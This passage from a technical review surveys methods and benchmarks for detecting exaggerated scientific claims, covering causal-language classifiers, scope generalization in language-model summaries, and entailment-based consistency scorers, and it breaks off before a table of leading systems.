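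The original scale also gives one of its lowest grades to claims of no effect, such as "Drug X has no effect on falls", even though these are strong claims. If a paper reported no clear evidence of an effect and its press release said there was no effect, both would probably count as statements of no relationship, and the comparison would show no change.

### Grading single sentences

Li and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on the words in each claim. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.72 on claims from papers and 0.61 on claims from press releases and news. Its most common mistake was to confuse correlations with causes, which are two levels apart on the four-level scale. Many sentences contain a causal verb in a subordinate clause unrelated to the main finding, and the classifier's only input was which words were present.

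When Li and colleagues gave two graduate students about 50 of these misclassified claims, the students' F1 scores were only 0.44 and 0.63. Using only claims the classifier had got wrong made the test hard by design, but the scores still suggest that some of the original grades are not obvious from the claim's text alone.

The same data show that hedge words are a poor guide to causal strength. Among the statements from papers, Li and colleagues found hedge words in 71% of those the coders had graded as plainly causal and 76% of those graded as correlational.

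Yu, Li and Wang (2019), in *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, labelled a larger and cleaner set of 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of PubMed abstracts on five health topics. For their 2020 study, Yu and colleagues labelled 2,076 sentences from the openings of 700 press releases. The best classifier in both studies was BioBERT, a language model pre-trained on biomedical papers.

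| Text | Labelled items | Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from papers (2017) | 820 | Support vector machine | 0.72 |
| Claims from press releases and news (2017) | 905 | Support vector machine | 0.61 |
| Conclusions of abstracts (2019) | 3,061 | Support vector machine | 0.72 |
| Conclusions of abstracts (2019) | 3,061 | BioBERT | 0.88 |
| Openings of press releases (2020) | 2,076 | BioBERT | 0.87 |
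| Openings of press releases, trained on abstracts too (2020) | 2,076 | BioBERT | 0.89 |

A support vector machine did no better on the 2019 sentences than on the 2017 claims from papers, so most of the improvement seems to come from the language model. More labelled sentences of the same kind would probably add little, since accuracy in the 2019 study levelled off after about 1,500 training sentences.

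Most of the remaining errors concern whether a sentence states a relationship at all, not how strong it is. In the 2019 test, BioBERT mislabelled 304 sentences, and 241 of those errors involved the category for sentences that state no relationship. One example says that training nurses in aromatherapy massage "is critical to achieving positive results", which sounds causal but is a remark about practice, not a finding of the study. Of the 1,492 sentences that annotators had labelled as correlations or direct causes, the classifier gave only 24 the other of those two labels. If someone has already picked out the sentence that states the finding, telling "associated with" from "reduces" is a nearly solved problem for this kind of text.

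These scores depend on very consistent labels. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.98 on the sentences from 30 abstracts in 2019, and one of them then labelled the rest. They worked from definitions and lists of typical cue words, such as "predictor" for correlation and "contribute to" for cause. The classifier's 0.88 therefore measures how well it learned to apply these definitions and cues, and readers without them might label the sentences quite differently.

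Yu, Li and Wang also applied the 2019 classifier to the conclusions of 28,217 observational studies published in English, leaving out conclusions that stated no relationship, and found direct causal language in 32% of them. A detector that uses the paper as its baseline will not flag a press release for repeating such a claim.

### From grades to an exaggeration rate

Yu and colleagues (2020) collected 16,431 pairs of papers and press releases about observational studies, dated from 2008 to 2020. They looked for the most serious kind of exaggeration, in which the paper reports only a correlation but the release states a direct cause.

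First, the classifier for abstracts grades every sentence in the paper's conclusion. The paper counts as correlational if at least one sentence states a correlation and none makes a causal claim, conditional or direct. This left 6,244 pairs. Then the classifier for press releases grades the headline and the first two sentences. The release counts as exaggerated if the headline states a direct cause. If the headline makes no claim (such as "Brain Power"), the release counts as exaggerated when at least one of the next two sentences states a direct cause and the other doesn't state anything weaker. By this rule, 1,391 releases (22%) were exaggerated.

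As Wright and Augenstein point out, this work did not test the method on matched pairs that people had labelled. But the published scores allow a rough correction. The classifier recognizes about 92% of direct causal sentences in press releases and wrongly gives that label to about 4.5% of the others. If it makes errors at the same rates when deciding these cases, the true rate r should satisfy

0.92r + 0.045(1 − r) = 0.223

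This gives a rate of about 20%, so the classifier's errors hardly change the overall estimate. They matter more for individual releases, because about one in six flagged releases would be a false alarm under the same assumption. The correction also doesn't cover releases whose causal claim is about something other than the paper's main finding, because the method doesn't check that the two texts relate the same variables.

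Yu and colleagues' 22% is similar to the earlier estimates, as they note, but partly by coincidence. Counting only the largest jumps in strength lowers their rate, while leaving out papers that already make causal claims raises it. The 1,391 cases they count are only 8.5% of all 16,431 pairs.

Comparisons between groups seem to depend much less on the scale than the exaggeration rates themselves do. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the seven levels to press releases from journals. Yu and colleagues give the rates as 33% for universities and 21% for journals. With the reader-based levels, the rates were 19% and 13%, and with Yu and colleagues' own classifier they were 25% and 17%. In all three cases, universities exaggerated about one and a half times as often as journals.

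### A benchmark of matched pairs

Wright and Augenstein needed expert-labeled pairs of matching sentences to test detectors properly. They started from the records of the two hand-coded studies. The records mostly contained the coders' paraphrases of each claim, so Wright and Augenstein retrieved the original texts, found the sentence closest to each paraphrase, and corrected the matches by hand. They dropped cases with missing or incorrect abstracts, which left 663 pairs.

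No one labelled these pairs for exaggeration directly. Wright and Augenstein converted the coders' grades to the four levels from 2017 and compared them:

- If the press release has the lower grade, it downplays the finding (113 pairs).
- If the grades are equal, the label is "same" (406 pairs).
- If the press release has the higher grade, it exaggerates (144 pairs).

Augenstein gives an example of an exaggerated claim from the underlying data. The abstract says that a blindfolded player's gesture in rock paper scissors "was predictive of" imitation by a sighted player. According to the press release, players subconsciously copy each other, "significantly increasing the chance of the game ending in a draw".

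Wright and Augenstein set aside 100 randomly chosen pairs for training and tested on the rest. A hundred examples are too few for ordinary training, so they used *pattern-exploiting training* (PET), which turns labelling into filling in a blank, something models such as RoBERTa have already learned to do by training on a huge amount of text. PET shows the model what scientists claim and what reporters claim, followed by "The reporters claims are" and a blank. Each possible word stands for a label: "identical" for "same", "preliminary" for a release that downplays the finding, and "mistaken" for one that exaggerates it.

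The model then learns to prefer the right words with a small amount of training. Models trained with different patterns label 7,741 unlabelled pairs, and a final classifier learns from their combined predictions. Wright and Augenstein also developed a multi-task version, which alternates between comparing pairs and filling in a blank about the strength of a single sentence's claim.

The words for exaggeration also include "wrong", "false" and "lies". An automatic search suggested candidates, and Wright and Augenstein removed those that made no sense. The final list equates exaggeration with falsehood, although an exaggerated claim can be true. This might make it harder for the model to fill the blank correctly, but nobody has tested whether more neutral words would work better.

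The table gives the macro-F1 for each method. "Score-and-compare" means grading each sentence separately and checking which grade is higher.

| Method | Judging pairs directly | Score-and-compare, 200 training sentences | Score-and-compare, 4,500 training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| PET | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Multi-task PET | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A model that always answered "same" would have a macro F1 of about 0.25, because its F1 would be 0.76 for that class and zero for the other two. The model trained on pairs in the ordinary way scored only slightly higher, and Wright and Augenstein confirm that it mostly predicted the majority class.

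The best results for the two approaches are 0.47 and 0.61, but the comparison is not fair because the model that scored 0.61 learned from 4,500 graded sentences. In the middle column, both versions of multi-task PET used the same 100 labelled pairs and 200 graded sentences and differed only in their main task. The gap between them is 10 points instead of 14.

Even those 10 points probably overstate the advantage of score-and-compare, since the exaggeration labels come from comparing grades. If a press release keeps the causal verb but drops "in some patients", a model that judges the pair directly might reasonably call this exaggeration, but its answer would be marked wrong under the benchmark. The direct approach also has very few exaggerated pairs to learn from, only about 22 in a random sample of 100.

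Multi-task training improves on ordinary PET by less than a point when the main task is grading sentences. Wright and Augenstein got about the same gain by training the model to predict missing words in text from the benchmark's training pairs. The test set has roughly 120 exaggerated pairs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Why the grades are worse on the benchmark

The model that scored 0.61 reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.64 when it graded single sentences from the benchmark. Its training sentences came from the same two collections on which BioBERT had scored 0.88 and 0.89. The choice of language model can't explain much of this drop, because an ordinary BERT model scored within three points of BioBERT in the 2019 and 2020 studies.

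A likelier cause is a mismatch between the scales. Wright and Augenstein treat the training and test labels as following the same scheme, but the definitions differ in at least two places:

- **"Can":** "Drug X can reduce falls" is a conditional cause in the benchmark and a direct cause in the 2020 training data.
- **Null results:** The lowest grade in the benchmark is for statements that there is no relationship. In the training data it is for sentences that don't mention one, such as comments on a study's limitations. Yu and colleagues label a null result by its wording, so "not associated with" counts as a correlation.

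A model that learned its training labels perfectly would therefore still make errors on the benchmark. The mismatch over "can" affects the distinction between conditional and direct causal claims, and Wright and Augenstein found the most errors when one text made a conditional claim and the other a direct one. The models also struggled when both claims were direct. They did best when both texts reported correlations, or when the abstract reported a correlation and the press release went further.

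Some of these errors must come from the sentences themselves, because one small word far from the verb can separate a conditional cause from a direct one. Regrading the sentences that contain "can" would show how many errors come from the labels. No one has done this yet, but 0.61 probably underestimates what this method can achieve.

The detectors are best at catching correlations restated as causes and worst at catching dropped hedges, such as "may reduce" becoming "reduces". This is a problem for checking language models, which often drop hedges. Counting hedges would catch many of these cases, so combining the two methods seems worth trying.

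### Labelling several kinds of change at once

Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that labels of "true" and "false" miss the subtle changes common in science journalism. He proposes first finding texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how it changes between them. The benchmark covers only the second step. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* introduced SPICED for the first step, a dataset that pairs findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with findings from news stories and tweets. Each pair has a score from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same).

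A high score on this scale doesn't mean that the claims are equally strong. Wührl and colleagues took pairs with scores above 4, left out the ones that were nearly identical, and had people label 800 of them for changes in strength. They tried asking annotators to judge everything at once, but agreement was very low, so they made four separate tasks:

- **Causality:** choose between no relation stated, correlation, causation, and an explicit statement of no relation.
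- **Certainty:** rate the finding on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain".
- **Generality:** read both versions and decide which is more general, or whether they are equal.
- **Sensationalism:** pick the most and the least sensational of four findings.

For causality and certainty, the annotators graded each text separately, and Wührl and colleagues compared the grades within each pair. They report that the causal relation changed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. These rates are much higher than those in the press-release studies, but they are probably due largely to noise.

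Annotators' chance-corrected agreement on causality was only 0.21. If chance agreement was between 0.3 and 0.4, which is plausible for four labels used unevenly, two annotators who read the same sentence would agree about 45% to 53% of the time. The labels for papers and for their news stories or tweets agreed 45.5% of the time, so they differed about as often as two annotators' labels for one sentence would. Wührl and colleagues combined several annotators' answers using a model that gives more weight to reliable annotators, which should reduce the noise, but it is unclear by how much.

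The direction of the changes is more informative, because random errors should go both ways about equally often. Certainty rose in 33% of pairs and therefore fell in about 27%, which is close to balanced. The trend in generality is clearer. The news version was more general in 43% of pairs and the paper in 29%, while for tweets the figures were 67% and 17%. Annotators agreed no better on generality than on causality, but random errors are hard to reconcile with such a lopsided result. Tweets, at least, seem to widen claims, perhaps because they have little room for details.

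Yu's annotators used four similar categories for causal claims, and their agreement was 0.95 or higher. But they shared rules about cue words, whereas Wührl's annotators each labelled only 12 items per task and had no chance to agree on rules. Wührl's 0.21 is probably closer to the agreement among educated readers who decide for themselves whether a sentence makes a causal claim.

Models that Wührl and colleagues trained on these labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 for causality, 0.56 for certainty and 0.57 for generality. For sensationalism, the correlation with the human scores was 0.61. These results are respectable given the labels, since one annotator's causality labels had an F1 of only 0.38 when scored against another's. But the causality and certainty results measure how well the models grade single findings, and a detector has to compare two such grades, each with its own errors.

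The trained models consistently beat large language models that were given only a few examples in a prompt. This result is from early 2024, and language models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what prompting can do now. The labels may also favor trained models, which, unlike prompted models, can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators.

Prompted models might have causal biases of their own. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models lists of patients in which those who took a medicine recovered exactly as often as those who didn't. On a scale where 0 means that the medicine doesn't work, the average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models are old, and they may just have avoided the ends of the scale. A model could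 also be bad at judging whether a medicine works but good at judging how strongly a sentence claims that it does, since these are different tasks.

### Gaps in the data

Most of the labelled text is about health. The Yu datasets are even narrower because they use only abstracts with a separate conclusions section, which about a third of the papers have. Augenstein notes that having this section makes the main claim much easier to find. Wührl's pairs also cover other fields, and certainty rose in 44% of the computer science pairs compared with 29% in medicine. The labels are so noisy that this difference may not be real, but it would be risky to assume that a detector trained on health research works equally well in other fields.

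The datasets also reduce each text to a single claim. Yu and colleagues removed sentences that made more than one type of claim, 65 in 2019 and 24 in 2020. They would have removed the drug X sentence, which has both an association and a conditional cause. The benchmark has only one sentence from each text, so it ignores any caveats in the rest of the press release. If the headline is "Sugary drinks raise blood pressure" and the fifth paragraph has a caveat that the study can't prove this, a detector trained on these pairs uses only the headline. Sumner and colleagues found such caveats to be rare in press releases, but a careful language model may add them often.

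People wrote all the press releases in the benchmark, so scores on it don't show how a detector would handle a model's plain-language summaries or close paraphrases. Wright and Augenstein warn that detectors may do worse on releases that simplify their source more, and the same could be true of a model's summaries. Close paraphrases may be difficult for the opposite reason, since they can change little in a sentence beyond one verb.

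Collecting more pairs has become easier. Wang and Yu (2021), in *Linking Health News to Research Literature*, built a search system that identifies the right paper for 89% of news articles, compared with 32% for an earlier approach. Labelling the pairs is still slow, and only a minority of them are exaggerated. The benchmark's test set has about 120 exaggerated pairs, so if a detector caught 60% of them, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin would be wider for shifts from conditional to direct causal claims, since these are only some of the exaggerated pairs.

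## Detecting claims that are widened in scope

A claim can widen in scope without losing a hedge or gaining a causal verb, so a hedge count and a causal-language detector would both miss the change. Suppose the source is "In these men, drug X was associated with fewer falls" and the output is "Drug X is associated with fewer falls". Both sentences state a correlation without a hedge, but the source describes what happened to one group of men, while the output could be about anyone who ever takes the drug.

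Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full medical articles. They checked the sentences that state results for three markers, shown here with invented examples:

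| Marker | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic statement (present tense, about a whole category, with no quantity such as "many") | Drug X is associated with fewer falls |
| Present tense | In these men, drug X is associated with fewer falls |
| Advice | Older men should consider drug X |

A text with at least one marker counts as "generalized" and a text with none as "restricted". A summary overgeneralizes if it is generalized and its source is restricted.

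Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication coded every text by hand, using criteria registered in advance. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, about 2% of the total. Agreement between coders (kappa) was between 0.79 and 0.95, far above the 0.2 or so for Wührl and colleagues' generality labels. The markers are mostly grammatical, so coders can agree on them without agreeing on how broad a claim is.

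### How often models widened claims

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalized. The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts were generalized. The systematic prompt told the model to work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
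| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |

The study's headline range of 26% to 73% comes from LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. These figures are somewhat low because the 20 abstracts that were already generalized couldn't get worse. With the accuracy prompt, LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized 73 of the 80 restricted abstracts, or 91%. The Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may have quite different rates.

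Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 across all models, compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but they haven't tested the idea. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a demand for accuracy pushes models to sound certain, so that they drop hedges and conditions but narrow the scope of their claims. This is also untested, and the prediction about scope fits badly with the original result, in which markers of wider scope became more common.

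At a temperature of 0, where a model's output is less random, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with people on 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times" as likely as the human ones to contain broad generalizations, but this figure is a ratio of odds (4.85), which exaggerates the difference in frequency. If 30% of the human summaries contained such generalizations, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have generalized much more often.

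### Mostly a measure of tense

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the results down by marker. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, for example, both are 41. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is in the present tense and advice usually is too. In practice, a text counts as generalized if it states at least one result in the present tense.

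This makes the method easy to automate, since a program that found the sentences stating results and checked their verb tense should reproduce most of the labels. But it also makes the rates depend heavily on journal style. Top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, and only 20 of their 100 abstracts were generalized, compared with 88 of the 100 from science journals. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries added 30 generalized texts in medicine and only 3 in science. Much of the measured effect could come from models using their usual present tense to summarize papers that report results in the past tense.

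Some of the changes are still serious. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than a placebo at two specific doses over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes. Another abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Each summary counts as one overgeneralization, although the second keeps the population and the comparison with patients who didn't have surgery.

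The rule also misses some real widening. Changing "in 200 men over 65" to "in older people" extends the claim about drug X to women, but the sentence is still in the past tense and gives no advice, so the rule would classify it as restricted.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence on whether ordinary readers think these changes make a claim bigger. They had a language model make small edits to scientific claims, and three people judged the results without knowing which sentence had been edited. A majority agreed that the claim had grown in 34 of 42 cases where the edit widened the population, but in only 26 of 45 where it turned an observation into a standing fact, mostly by changing the tense. The annotators agreed with each other about equally often on both kinds of edit, but they thought many of the tense changes left the claim as it was.

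### Different readers, different scope

Whether a present-tense generic overstates a finding depends partly on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version and a hedged version. Participants saw one version of each and rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

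Averaged over all groups, past-tense claims scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged claims scored 0.30 points lower, but the groups differed a good deal. The figures in the last column of the table are approximate because they combine the published average with the published differences between groups.

| Reader | Rating of generics compared with laypeople | Change from generic to past tense |
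|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | – | −0.25 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.75 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.5 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | About 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | About 0 |

So changing "was" to "is" widens a claim considerably for a psychologist, slightly for a layperson and hardly at all for these two models. No single label can be right for all of them, so a detector's designers need to specify whose reading it should predict. For plain-language summaries, that should presumably be a layperson's, and tense then deserves much less weight than Peters and Chin-Yee give it. They recommend that developers make models summarize results in the past tense, but this would probably do little to stop laypeople from generalizing. Naming the people studied might do more, but the experiment didn't vary that.

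Peters and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the ratings. Someone who thinks the statin claim applies to nearly everyone may be relying on what they know about statins rather than on the wording. This affects the first column more than the second, because every conclusion appeared in all three versions, so prior knowledge should mostly cancel out between them.

The study also asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording would best report a typical finding. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the bare generic, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. A preference like ChatGPT-5's could be one reason models put so many generics in their summaries.

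### Comparing population, conditions and time

A better scope detector would ignore tense, or give it little weight, and check whether the limits on the original claim are still there. It would first extract those limits from both texts. For the dulaglutide example, the result might look like this:

| Element | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
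| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not stated |
| Comparison | Placebo | Not stated |
| Time | 26 weeks | Not stated |
| Outcome | Better control of blood sugar, no effect on BMI | Better control of blood sugar, safety |

The detector then has to decide which differences matter. Leaving out "with or without metformin or basal insulin" hardly widens the population, but leaving out the 26 weeks could turn a short-term result into a long-term claim. The output might also give the missing detail in an earlier sentence, so the detector has to search the whole text before it flags an omission. When both texts name a population, it has to treat "older people" as broader than "men over 65".

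Extraction is the more developed step. Medical researchers have long wanted to extract a trial's population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO) automatically, to help them find the right trials for a systematic review. *Sent2Span* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) locates these phrases without training data in which experts have marked them, and *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition* (Hao, Duan and Wang, 2026) compares prompting with fine-tuning for the same task. Time isn't one of the four elements, so a scope detector would have to add it.

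In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude 2 extracted 58 items from each of ten trials and got 95% of them right, though accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% depending on the type of information. Newer models should do better, but errors add up when a detector has to get several items right in two texts. If it needs three items from each text and has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all six right about 74% of the time.

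Even people find the comparison step harder. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of trials element by element, and their agreement about the population was only 0.47 on a version of kappa. Agreement on grammatical markers is much higher, but comparing populations is closer to what a scope detector should measure.

Some systems already try to compare the scope of a claim with that of its source. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a set of language-model agents that write systematic reviews and check their own drafts for 12 kinds of overclaiming. For example, they look for claims about all cancer patients when the study covered only one type of breast cancer, and claims of a "long-term survival benefit" based on 12 months of data.

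In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. A language-model judge then labelled the claims that went beyond their quotations. It labelled only 115 of about 7,000 claims (1.6%) as widening the population.

The low rate doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee. Guidelines already consist of general advice, so using the present tense or making a recommendation wouldn't count as a change. The judge also gave each claim only one label, so some of the more than 2,700 claims it labelled as containing an unsupported addition may also have been too broad. Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with two people on whether the quotation supported the claim, and found good agreement (kappa of 0.81 and 0.86). They didn't check the scope label, so its accuracy is unknown.

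There are two more direct tests of accuracy, and neither is encouraging. One is the macro-F1 of 0.57 on Wührl and colleagues' generality labels. In the other, Chen and colleagues tested seven language models on the edits that people had confirmed, choosing a cut-off for each model so that harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence, changed its verdict at most 10% of the time. The average detection rates were:

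- 45% when the edit strengthened a quantifier or extended the claim to a neighbouring area
- 38% when it removed a condition, which Chen and colleagues class as a change in strength and not scope
- 36% when it turned an observation into a standing fact
- 30% when it widened the population

The seven models varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 catching 63% of the scope edits and Llama 4 Scout catching 10%. All seven were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better. The seven also had to notice the change without first extracting the elements of either text. Giving a judge those elements might help, since a missing "26 weeks" is easier to spot in a table than in a fluent sentence.

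## Entailment and factual-consistency models

Hedge counts, causal grades and scope checks each detect one kind of strengthening. An *entailment model* could in principle detect all three. It takes two texts and estimates how likely a reader would be to accept that the second follows from the first. Most of these models classify the pair as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", where neutral means the first text doesn't settle whether the second is true.

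A strong claim entails weaker versions of itself, but not the reverse. For example, "drug X reduces fracture risk" entails "drug X may reduce fracture risk", which doesn't entail the first claim. An output is therefore stronger than its source if it entails the source and the source doesn't entail it. Running an entailment model in both directions should show whether the strength changed and which way.

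An ideal model would give these answers for the running example, "In 200 men over 65, drug X was associated with fewer falls and may reduce fracture risk":

| Change in the output | Source entails output? | Output entails source? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Linked to" replaces "associated with" | Yes | Yes | Same strength |
| Dropped hedge | No | Yes | Exaggerates |
| Association turned into cause | No | Yes | Exaggerates |
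| Added advice | No | Yes | Exaggerates |
| Added background ("Drug X is a tablet") | No | Yes | Exaggerates |
| Falls left out | Yes | No | Downplays |
| Falls left out and hedge dropped | No | No | Unclear |
| Widened scope ("In older people") | No | No | Unclear |

The test correctly flags the dropped hedge and the new causal claim. It also flags the advice and the harmless remark about tablets, but only because they are new. Leaving out the falls looks like downplaying, although the claim about fractures is as strong as in the source. When an output both leaves something out and drops a hedge, entailment fails in both directions, so the test can't distinguish the exaggeration from a change of subject.

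Widened scope fails for a different reason. "In older people" doesn't entail the source because it doesn't mention 200 men, but removing the number wouldn't help much, because an association among older people in general might be absent among the men. A broader claim entails a narrower one only when it is universal. "Drug X helps all older people" entails that it helps all men over 65, but most scientific findings are about averages.

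Almost every summary leaves something out, so in practice the second direction is informative only for close paraphrases or already matched single claims. It works well for comparing "drug X may reduce fracture risk" with "drug X reduces fracture risk", but finding those two claims in two long texts is the matching problem again.

Readers can disagree even about a perfect match, because "may" often suggests that the writer doesn't know. A reader who takes it that way could deny that "reduces" implies "may reduce". A model trained on such readers' labels would label the pair "neutral" in both directions.

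### Do models get the direction right?

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 language models on inferences involving words such as "probably" and "might". A typical prompt states that someone is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that they might be there. Inferences from "must" to "probably" and from "probably" to "might" are valid, while those from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certain" are invalid. The benchmark has ten valid patterns and three invalid ones, and the models had to answer yes or no, with step-by-step reasoning turned off wherever possible.

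These are the results for five of the models on questions without a negation:

| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3% |

A two-way test needs both answers to be right. If the errors were independent, Opus 4.7 would get both right for about 78% of pairs (0.89 × 0.87) and GPT-5.4-mini for about 60%. Qwen3 0.6B outputs "yes" for nearly everything, so the test would label almost every pair equally strong.

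The figures probably understate how well the models handle strength. One of the invalid patterns tests a different mistake, inferring that two events will probably both happen because each is probable. It makes up two of the four invalid templates, so a model that always accepted this inference but never confused "might" with "probably" or "probably" with "certain" would score about 50%. Sonnet 4.6's 65% could be mostly due to this fallacy. Newer models, or the same ones with reasoning turned on, may also do better.

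Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Across all the models, it was 68% for "Does it follow that…?" and 29% for "Does it not follow that…?", perhaps because the negated question seems to invite agreement. When prompting a model for entailment, it is better to ask the question without a negation.

Hasan and colleagues didn't include classifiers trained specifically on entailment, and the older research on those is not encouraging. Some of it concerns verbs that introduce a claim. "Someone knows that the drug works" entails that the drug works, but "someone hopes that the drug works" does not. *SETI* (2023) tests this contrast by placing a statement after "Someone knows that" or a similar phrase and checking whether a model infers the bare statement. The same contrast separates "the trial established that" from "the researchers suspect that", so a model that misses it won't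 flag an output that deletes "the researchers suspect that".

*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) found that entailment models labelled sentences whose verbs affect certainty by their similarity to the training examples. Models trained only on verbs like "know" labelled sentences with other verbs by how similar those verbs were to the ones in training. Each verb has its own effect on certainty, so a model that relies on similarity will often be wrong about verbs that were rare in its training data.

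*Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining* (2021) reports that ignoring certainty helps systems that search large collections of text for rules such as "buying something entails owning it". The rule still holds with hedges, since "may buy" entails "may own", so ignoring the hedges gives the system more examples to learn from. A system can therefore be good at general inference while discarding the words needed to detect overclaiming. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that language models of the time also struggled with hypothetical statements, which in that study included sentences with "may", "might" and "it is unlikely that".

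### How consistency scorers use entailment

A *factual-consistency scorer* checks whether the source entails the output, but not the reverse, so a summary doesn't lose points for being short. Its score doesn't distinguish exaggerations from inventions or plain mistakes, because all three count as unsupported.

Early entailment models could handle only a sentence or two at a time. SummaC, from 2022, gets around this by splitting both texts into sentences and running an entailment model on every pair. In the simpler of its two versions, each output sentence gets the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and the final score is the average:

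score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(sourceᵢ, outputⱼ)

Here e is the probability of entailment and n is the number of output sentences. The other version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained network that uses all of a sentence's scores. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) describes a cruder alternative that labels each output sentence consistent or inconsistent and reports the share labeled consistent.

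Splitting the source can separate a claim from its caveat. If a paper contains the sentences "Drug X reduced fractures. This result is preliminary and needs confirmation", the first sentence on its own fully supports an output that omits the caveat.

Taking the maximum entailment score across source sentences favors the reading of the source that best supports the output. A paper might hedge its conclusion but also contain the sentence "We hypothesized that drug X reduces fracture risk". If the entailment model wrongly treats that sentence as support for "drug X reduces fracture risk", the output gets a high score no matter how cautious the rest of the paper is.

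Averaging sentence scores can hide an exaggerated sentence. If nine sentences in a ten-sentence summary score 0.95 and the exaggerated one scores 0.20, the average is 0.875, only slightly below the 0.95 the summary would get if every sentence were supported. Reporting the lowest score would avoid this, although it wouldn't help with a summary whose sentences are each supported but together overstate the source.

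AlignScore (2023) still splits texts and combines the scores, but its underlying model was trained on a mixture of tasks, not just entailment, and takes longer passages of the source as input. Longer passages should make it easier to keep a claim and its caveat together. MiniCheck (2024) is a small language model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims.

Other systems first split the output into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact. This helps isolate errors, but it can also change the strength of a claim. If the splitter turns the running example into "drug X was associated with fewer falls" and "drug X reduces fracture risk", the scorer will reject a hedged output because of the splitter's mistake.

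### The leading systems in 2026

The main benchmark for these scorers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The scores for the first four systems in the table come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), and the rest come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

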